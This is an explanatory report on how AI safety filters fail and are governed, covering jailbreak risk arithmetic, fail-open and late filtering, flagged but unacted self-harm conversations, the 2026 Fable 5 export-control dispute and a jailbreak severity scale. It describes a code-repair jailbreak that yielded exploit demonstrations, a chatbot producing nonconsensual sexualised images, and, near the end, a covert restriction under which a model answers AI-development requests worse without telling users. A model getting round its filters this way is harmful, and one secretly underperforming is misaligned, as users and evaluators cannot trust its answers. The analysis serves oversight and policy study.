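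expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

- α is the share of uses that come from an attacker.
- σ is the attacker's chance of getting a prohibited text past the filter.
- λ is the smallest loss that such a text causes.

Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs society $1 million. The expected loss is at least 10 cents per use. A filter that stops all but one attack in a thousand lowers this minimum to a tenth of a cent. If someone then publishes a method that works one time in ten, and ten times as many people try it, the minimum rises to $1, even though the filter's error rate on ordinary traffic may not have changed.

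Publication also alerts the provider, and for most jailbreaks, engineers can then train the filter on the new method. Training wouldn't help against the time-lock construction, because even a filter with full details of the method couldn't solve the puzzle in time. The provider would have to change or withdraw the model.

Other papers have extended the impossibility results. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues for limits on guardrails from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the undecidability argument to AI agents that run programs. No filter can examine every program in advance and block exactly the dangerous ones. Amer and colleagues point out that if the policy prohibits a specific action, such as sending a payment, software that observes every action can still block it when the program attempts it.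 This doesn't work if the harm lies in the meaning of a text, because the software would have to judge the text before delivering it. For such cases, they advise policymakers to replace "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker.

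## How do filters fail when nobody is attacking them?

The attacks and proofs described so far assume that the filter runs on every request and that something happens when it flags one. On a live service, either assumption can fail without an attacker.

### The filter is down or late

Software that relies on a separate filter needs a rule for what to do when the filter doesn't respond. It can fail closed, refusing the request, or fail open, letting the request through unchecked. Failing closed turns a fault in the filter into an outage for every customer. Failing open keeps the service running, but the model's refusal training may be the only protection left.

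Microsoft chose to have Azure's filter fail open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes, and the response contains an error code in place of the filter's verdicts. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Azure customers describe getting this error or an empty set of filter results, and one noticed that the message seemed to mean there had been no filtering. These few posts don't show how common the problem is, but customers have to check for it, because an application that reads only the text of the reply will treat an unfiltered reply like any other.

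A short outage matters more when the harm is common. If the hypothetical provider with 10 million exchanges a day lost its filter for ten minutes, about 69,000 exchanges would go unchecked. If one exchange in a million were harmful, the expected number of harmful exchanges among them would be 0.07. If one in a thousand contained abuse or sexual content that the filter normally blocks, the expected number would be about 69.

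A filter can also catch harmful text too late. Azure normally checks each segment of a streamed reply before sending it, but with asynchronous filtering, the text goes straight to the user while the filter checks it. When Microsoft (2023) introduced this option, it warned that some harmful text might reach users before the filter flagged it, and limited the option to approved customers.

Developers like asynchronous filtering for its speed. In the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a developer whose replies kept stalling switched to it and reported that the model began responding "in lightning speed". *Azure OpenAI Slow To Stream*, a help page from the web developer tools company Vercel, lists the same change as a fix that users have reported. A developer who follows this advice is fixing an interface problem and may not think of the change as a safety decision.

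If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the filter's verdict arrives three seconds late, the user already has 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. On Azure, late verdicts arrive as separate messages that refer to positions in the text, so the customer's application has to find the flagged text on the screen and remove it. By then the user may have read or copied it.

Microsoft also lets some approved customers switch filters off entirely. Yoshioka (2025), who had done so, asked on Microsoft's support site why the model still declined some requests. A moderator attributed the refusals to the model itself. An operator who tests a filter with a few prohibited requests could therefore get refusals from the model and wrongly conclude that the filter is on.

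### The filter detects something and nothing follows

A classifier's score has no effect until other software, or a person, acts on it. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI alleges that the company's moderation system scored every message and flagged 377 for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company already blocked requests for copyrighted text and certain images.

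If the figures are right, the choice of threshold doesn't explain why the conversations continued. A rule that ended a conversation at any score above 90% would have applied 23 times. The complaint also describes an ordinary false negative, in which the last photograph Raine uploaded scored 0% for self-harm although it showed preparations for his suicide.

The complaint presents the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but it takes the photograph's score from the Moderation API, which OpenAI also offers to outside developers. If the family's lawyers obtained any of the scores by running old messages through that tool, those scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems flagged while Raine was alive.

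OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The company also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively.

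The two sides' figures are compatible. The family alleged that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not (Fortune, 2025). Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, according to the complaint, so even 100 referrals could leave many of those mentions without a referral. No court had ruled on the allegations by December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that a group of such cases was before a San Francisco court.

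OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that the company's classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, but sometimes let through content they should block, usually because they underestimate its severity. It also says that the model's safety training can degrade over a long exchange. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later.

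According to the same post, if OpenAI detected a plan to hurt other people, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent, contact the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

If a filter ends a conversation automatically, a person in distress may lose the one contact that would have pointed them to help, and may conclude that being honest about their feelings is a mistake. The Raines allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an outright refusal with an instruction to keep listening and never quit the conversation. That rule is defensible, but it makes safety depend on the quality of each reply, which OpenAI says can decline in long conversations. A provider can also refuse details about methods while continuing to talk, or alert somebody who knows the user. OpenAI has since introduced safety notifications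 for parents and announced a feature that lets adults choose a contact for it to notify.

A case in Canada shows how much can depend on what people do after software flags an account. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities". According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided the case didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. In February 2026, the account holder allegedly killed eight people before killing herself.

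Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that, according to the lawsuits, OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. In both accounts, the company detected the activity about eight months before the attack. Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented it, and a lower threshold for such calls would also send officers to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

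### The protection depends on where the user is

People reach the same model through channels such as a website, a phone app, a social network or an API. The operator has to install and configure protection on each one.

Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on the social network X and through a separate app and website. In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly as replies. On 9 January, X limited image generation in these replies to paying subscribers, but subscribers could still make such requests, and people without a subscription could still use the separate app.

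On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images on X in countries where they are illegal. X called these "technological measures", which could mean a filter, new training or a changed system prompt.

Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and each other, in mid-January and again near the end of the month. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing sexualised images, but the chatbot still produced them for most of the reporters' requests, including when they said the person in the picture had not consented. Competing chatbots declined the same requests. The sample was small and the reporters chose the prompts, so the results don't give a failure rate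 for ordinary use. But they show that restricting public replies on X did not protect people from the same company's chatbot. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

Some differences between surfaces are deliberate. In 2025, OpenAI blocked more content on ChatGPT for minors and logged-out users. Others are temporary, as when Anthropic's retrained biology filter reached the company's own apps before the cloud services. In Grok's case, the difference left the people in the photographs unprotected, and they could not control which surface someone else used.

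### Every message passes, but the conversation does not

A filter can check every message, act on every flag and still miss harm that is spread over many messages. Suppose a user writes one evening that he wants to hurt a former colleague. The next day, in a new conversation, he asks what time a particular office building closes. A filter that checks the second conversation on its own has no reason to block an ordinary question about opening hours.

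The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University makes a similar allegation in her lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times, she claims that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" in the accused shooter's conversations or was never designed to recognise the threat.

Small error rates also add up over long use. If a model responded safely to 99% of risky messages, a person who sent 377 of them would receive almost four unsafe replies on average. OpenAI's account of degrading safeguards suggests that the error rate may rise during a long conversation.

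The Raines argue in their complaint that OpenAI's testing hid this problem. According to their reading of a later OpenAI system card, GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions and 73.5% when they used conversations with several turns. If the second test also used harder questions, the length of the conversations explains only part of the drop.

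Providers have begun to track risky requests across exchanges. On its API, OpenAI counts high-risk requests to GPT-5 across a customer's organisation. If the organisation repeatedly reaches a high threshold, it gets an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the safety summaries that ChatGPT uses. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about a worrying conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only if it bears on a serious safety concern in a later conversation. ChatGPT might then refuse to give certain details or try to calm the user down. The main model makes that decision, so the summary supplements the content filter but is not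 itself a filter. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may later extend them to biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI tested its changes on simulated high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

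These results are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of unsafe replies. The cases were also deliberately difficult, so even with the starting rates, we couldn't tell how often ChatGPT fails in normal use.

OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken summary can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without summaries, but an average over everyday chats is weak evidence about the few people whose summaries are wrong. The method also requires OpenAI to keep sensitive information about people in distress.

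### What the failures leave behind

A standard accuracy test measures how often a classifier gives the correct verdict on a set of labelled texts. All the failures above can occur on a service whose classifier does well on that test.

| Failure | What the records may contain | Why the accuracy test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter down or switched off | Completed replies with an error code or no verdict | The testers make sure the classifier is running |
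| Verdict too late | A verdict with a later time stamp than the text it concerns | The test counts whether the verdict is right, not when it arrives |
| Flag without action | Scores and flags with no block, review or warning attached | Every correct flag improves the result |
| Gap between surfaces | Different settings on each surface, or no filter records from one of them | The test examines the classifier without the apps around it |
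| Pattern missed | Low scores for each message, with the pattern visible only across linked conversations | Each message really is harmless on its own, so the verdict counts as correct |

An operator can find unchecked replies without reading any messages, by comparing the number of completed requests with the number of filter verdicts. But finding a missed pattern requires the conversations, and a provider that has agreed not to store them may have nothing to examine.

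## What happened when the US government restricted a model over its filter?

In June 2026, the US government restricted an AI model for the first time, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its filter. The restriction lasted 18 days and ended once Anthropic had trained a new classifier and promised the government closer cooperation.

### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept users from reaching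 them.

A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company then got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both versions down.

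The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either version. US export law treats access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 pm it had shut Fable off for everyone.

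The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. It relied on export-control powers meant partly to keep technology from foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of those powers against every foreign person, regardless of country, unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

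### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon researchers' paper, which she describes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Moussouris founded Luta Security, helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and sent her the paper, but she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

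According to Moussouris, the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

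In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a different description. They said the problem was that Fable would write proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate how a flaw can be exploited. Both descriptions may refer to the same output, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June the company mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but on 30 June it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to locate weaknesses.

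Anthropic's main defence is that Fable's answers gave an attacker nothing new. The company says less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also says every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic is the only source for these results. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made the same argument about other models, but Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the paper.

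Even if the results are right, they show only that the technique produced nothing special on the code Amazon used. Mythos 5 is dangerous because it can find flaws that other models miss, and code with known or planted flaws is a poor test of that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a better test in *The Once and Future Fable 3 Fix This Code*. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable and the reported technique, and others would try with the weaker models. If Fable did better, the bypass would be serious. Anthropic asserts that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its published comparison uses Amazon's examples.

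### What the government and Amazon said

Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and the lack of detail in Lutnick's letter fits this complaint. But Anthropic had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, and Moussouris's account suggests that Anthropic had shared Amazon's paper with her before the order came. The company therefore knew about the technique, even if it had not seen the government's own analysis.

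The Commerce Department has disclosed little of that analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's assessments come from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for this type of letter. Cyber Security News (2026) attributes some of the concerns to reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA). If that is right, officials had more than Amazon's paper to consider.

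David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, gave a fuller account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also relays a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

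Both sides' accounts imply that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable when officials first asked. But the company may not have had a chance to fix the problem. Even a filter as small as HaloGuard 2.0 takes hours to train, so nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier for Fable in 90 minutes. By Friday afternoon, Anthropic could only withdraw the model or refuse.

Amazon has not explained why it went to the government. Its spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that the company doesn't share the details. Reports conflict on whether its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak himself. Kahn reports that he did so in a call to the White House, while Mowshowitz cites a Financial Times report that Jassy discussed only broader concerns about AI. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy raised the jailbreak.

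### The new classifier

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations regain access to Mythos 5, including for their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first because the list limited who could use it. Fable was open to anyone, so its return depended much more on the filter. Lutnick lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July.

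In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Fable may provide information that Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker.

This figure comes only from Anthropic and applies to one technique. As with refusal training, repeated attempts would raise an attacker's chance of getting through. A classifier trained on a known technique may also do worse against a variation of it.

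The repair made Fable less useful to programmers because the new classifier flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but doesn't say how many more, so nobody outside the company can weigh the extra false positives against the attacks prevented. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to remove the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. The result partly supports her warning, although she had also said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour.

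A few days after the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
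| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, though some false positives will occur |

Requests to repair known flaws count as benign on this list, so the Amazon technique is difficult to block. The exploit demonstration is harder to excuse, since Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic still calls what Amazon obtained routine defensive work, because weaker models could produce it too.

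The list also requires the classifiers to distinguish flaws that other models can find from flaws they can't. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check this directly, so it must estimate it from features such as the type of flaw or the complexity of the code. The right answer also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

Anthropic should still have had the conversations from the three days Fable was on sale, because its rule was to store them for 30 days. It could have searched them to check whether anyone besides the people who reported the technique had used it. Anthropic doesn't mention such a search in either of its two statements on the restriction.

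### CAISI's verdict

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement would be the most valuable evidence in the case, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, but we know of it only through Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that days after a 2 June presidential order on AI, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

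There is some indirect support. Johnson reported on the news site CyberScoop that both the company and the department described an agreement to release the models with new guardrails and classifiers, and Lutnick lifted the controls. That makes a damning test result unlikely, but it doesn't establish how CAISI worded its conclusion, how long it tested or what it couldn't break.

If CAISI does the department's assessments and, as reported, considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the technical case for the order is hard to see. CAISI may have reached its view only after 12 June, or officials may have thought strong safeguards were still not good enough for a model with these abilities.

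### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

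- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level output, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models somebody needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
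- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The assessor adds up the scores, and the total determines a provisional level. But if the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. In Anthropic's examples, a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

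Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if attackers can combine the jailbreak with another one. This prevents a company from scoring a jailbreak as serious and then lowering its level, though the company still has discretion when it chooses the four scores.

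Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Hypothetical scores of 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponisation and 1 for discoverability would total 8. If the same jailbreak produced the same output today, the capability gain would be 0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. Scoring would stop at CJS-0, and the other four points would not count.

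This makes sense when one attacker is choosing among tools, because blocking Fable from finding a flaw that a free scanner also finds protects nobody. But the rule means that a jailbreak counts as less serious once competitors release models with the same weakness. If several companies each compare their model with the others', all of them can score 0, and none has much reason to improve its filter.

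The Amazon technique would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. That rating depends on whether the technique would reveal more on harder code, which is disputed. Under the draft scale, the developer could answer that question alone. As of late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft.

A few days earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed its own four axes for rating how serious a jailbreak is in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Three overlap with Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the content it unlocks is, and how easily others can obtain it. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that survives a long conversation or a series of actions with software tools. Depth would help describe UK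 AISI's attack on Fable 5, which succeeded on single questions well before it succeeded on sequences of actions.

### Is a narrow bypass enough, and who decides?

Anthropic argues that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. Evidence from other models supports this. CNAS notes that in April 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, a broader failure than any publicly reported for Fable, and the US government did not take GPT-5.5 off the market.

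An administration official responded to the charge of inconsistency by telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a small hole in Fable's filter matters more than a large one in a weaker model's because it could expose more dangerous capabilities. Sacks similarly argued that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. This is a good reason to investigate quickly, since a narrow bypass can be the first sign of a wider one, but a weaker reason to keep a model offline once tests show that the bypass exposes only capabilities that other models already offer.

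The order also hurt security by cutting off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software, although the reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks the jailbreak claim was nonsense, but still believes Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and argued afterwards, because a later request might be better founded and a precedent of compliance would then be valuable. His argument supports a short pause while the two sides examine the evidence, but not an order with no stated reason or criteria for ending it.

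Four House members, two from each party, asked the department for those criteria on 18 June. In Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other models had the same ability and who could restore access. In August, senators were still objecting that the department had cited an undisclosed concern and settled the matter out of public view, according to Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releases, but that more regulation did not equate to more national security.

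Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it does so under a law with a transparent process grounded in technical facts. As part of the relaunch, the company promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them about significant jailbreaks, and to share new safeguards for independent testing. These commitments are voluntary and cover only Anthropic. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, after discussions with the administration.

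None of the parties to the Fable dispute was neutral. Anthropic was selling the model, Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and one of its main cloud suppliers, and the administration was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk before the government chose a response. Both agencies are part of the government, but they would have to make the comparison with other models themselves. In Fable's case, only Anthropic has reported such a comparison.

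## What would an inspector miss by examining only the model?

An inspector who had only Claude Fable 5's weights could not have judged the complaint behind the export controls, because the complaint was about the filter. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 wherever Fable 5's classifiers don't act. In cybersecurity, the classifiers act so often that Fable 5 performs much like the older Opus 4.8, although Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

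Some repairs to the model's behaviour are also outside the weights. Before the June release, Anthropic found that the new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai and left the retraining for later models. An inspector who tested only the weights would find the problem but miss this repair. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so a good result on Claude.ai may not hold for another company's app built on the same model.

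### The parts that decide what a user receives

| Part | What it determines | Who holds it | How quickly it can change while the main model stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model weights | What the model can do, and what its refusal training makes it decline | The developer, or anyone who downloads an open model | Not applicable, since new weights make a new model |
| System prompt and other run-time adjustments | How the model behaves on one service or for selected requests | The developer or the application builder | Minutes for a prompt, longer for anything that needs training |
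| Classifier weights or rules | Which texts score as harmful | Whoever runs the filter | Hours to train a small classifier; under three weeks for Anthropic's response to the Amazon report |
| Written policy | What the filter is supposed to block and permit | The filter's operator, who may publish part of it | At once if the classifier gets its policy at run time, otherwise after retraining |
| Thresholds | The balance between mistaken blocks and misses | The filter's operator, or a customer where the host allows changes | Minutes, since a threshold is a number in the settings |
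| Routing and fallback rules | Whether a flagged request leads to an error or another model's answer | The provider, and API customers who set up their own fallback | Minutes to days |
| Account tiers | Which boundary applies to a particular user | The provider | At once for a single account |
| Surfaces covered | Whether the filter runs on the app, website, API or cloud service in use | The operator of each surface | Days, and not always on every surface together |
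| Logs | What anyone can reconstruct afterwards | The provider, the customer or nobody | As soon as the storage rules change; deletion is permanent |
| Change history | Which version of each part was running on a given day | The provider, if it keeps one | A new entry with every change; gaps are hard to fill later |

Only the item in the first row is in the weights file. The logs and the change history don't affect the reply, but without them an inspector who receives a complaint about a reply from March may be unable to find out which classifier and threshold were in use then.

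### Results that depend on the account

Test results for GPT-6 Astra depend on the tester's account, because OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. Suppose Astra declines 60% of dual-use security tasks from an ordinary account and 95% from a higher-risk one. Either rate would be accurate for some users. Testing can also change the account's status, because an inspector who opens an account and sends hundreds of requests for attack code looks much like an attacker. If OpenAI moves the account to the stricter setting halfway through the test, the inspector will record an average refusal rate of 77.5%, which is not accurate for either setting.

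Vetted accounts have the opposite effect. OpenAI notes that it obtained its published results for Astra's exploit development through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, and not in the default configuration. That is a sensible way to measure how dangerous the model can be, but readers who apply the results to the public service will overestimate what an ordinary customer can get from it. Tests of an ordinary account may not show everything a thief could do with a vetted one.

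Safeguards can also treat the same person differently depending on how they access the model. OpenAI uses a monitor to detect unauthorised actions by Astra itself. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

### The invisible restriction on AI development

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its 319-page system card included a passage on requests for help with "frontier LLM development", such as building pipelines for a model's initial training, building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted the passage on his blog, highlighted how this restriction differed from those on cybersecurity and biology. For those two subjects, Fable 5 passed the request to another model and notified the user.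 For AI development, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively than it could.

The passage named three methods as examples, without saying which of them Anthropic was using:

- Prompt modification changes the text before the model processes it, for instance by adding an instruction.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that software adds to the model's activations while it writes, to push the output in a chosen direction.
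- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights, which software can switch on for selected requests.

All three can leave the original weights unchanged, so an inspector could compare the main weights file from before and after the restriction took effect and find no difference.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An inspector who sampled 1,000 requests at random would have a 74% chance of including no affected requests, and nothing in the replies would identify any that were included. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have weakened the answers to roughly 30% of their requests. That share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be.

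Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could help other developers build powerful models without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban through the system would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it. A spokesperson later gave a national-security reason as well, saying the safeguards should keep Claude from eroding the lead of the US and its allies in chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's assurance that the interventions would otherwise have minimal effect on the model's behaviour.

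Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of the objections that came within hours. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. The most practical complaint came from Nathan Lambert, who builds open models. He wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the model in his own field because he could not tell a weak answer from a deliberately weakened one.

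Outside evaluators would have had the same difficulty. A university group testing how well Fable 5 could do AI research would have unknowingly measured the weakened version. The low score would have understated the model's ability to accelerate AI development, which was the ability that worried Anthropic. If the block had been visible, the group could at least have counted the refusals and reported them separately.

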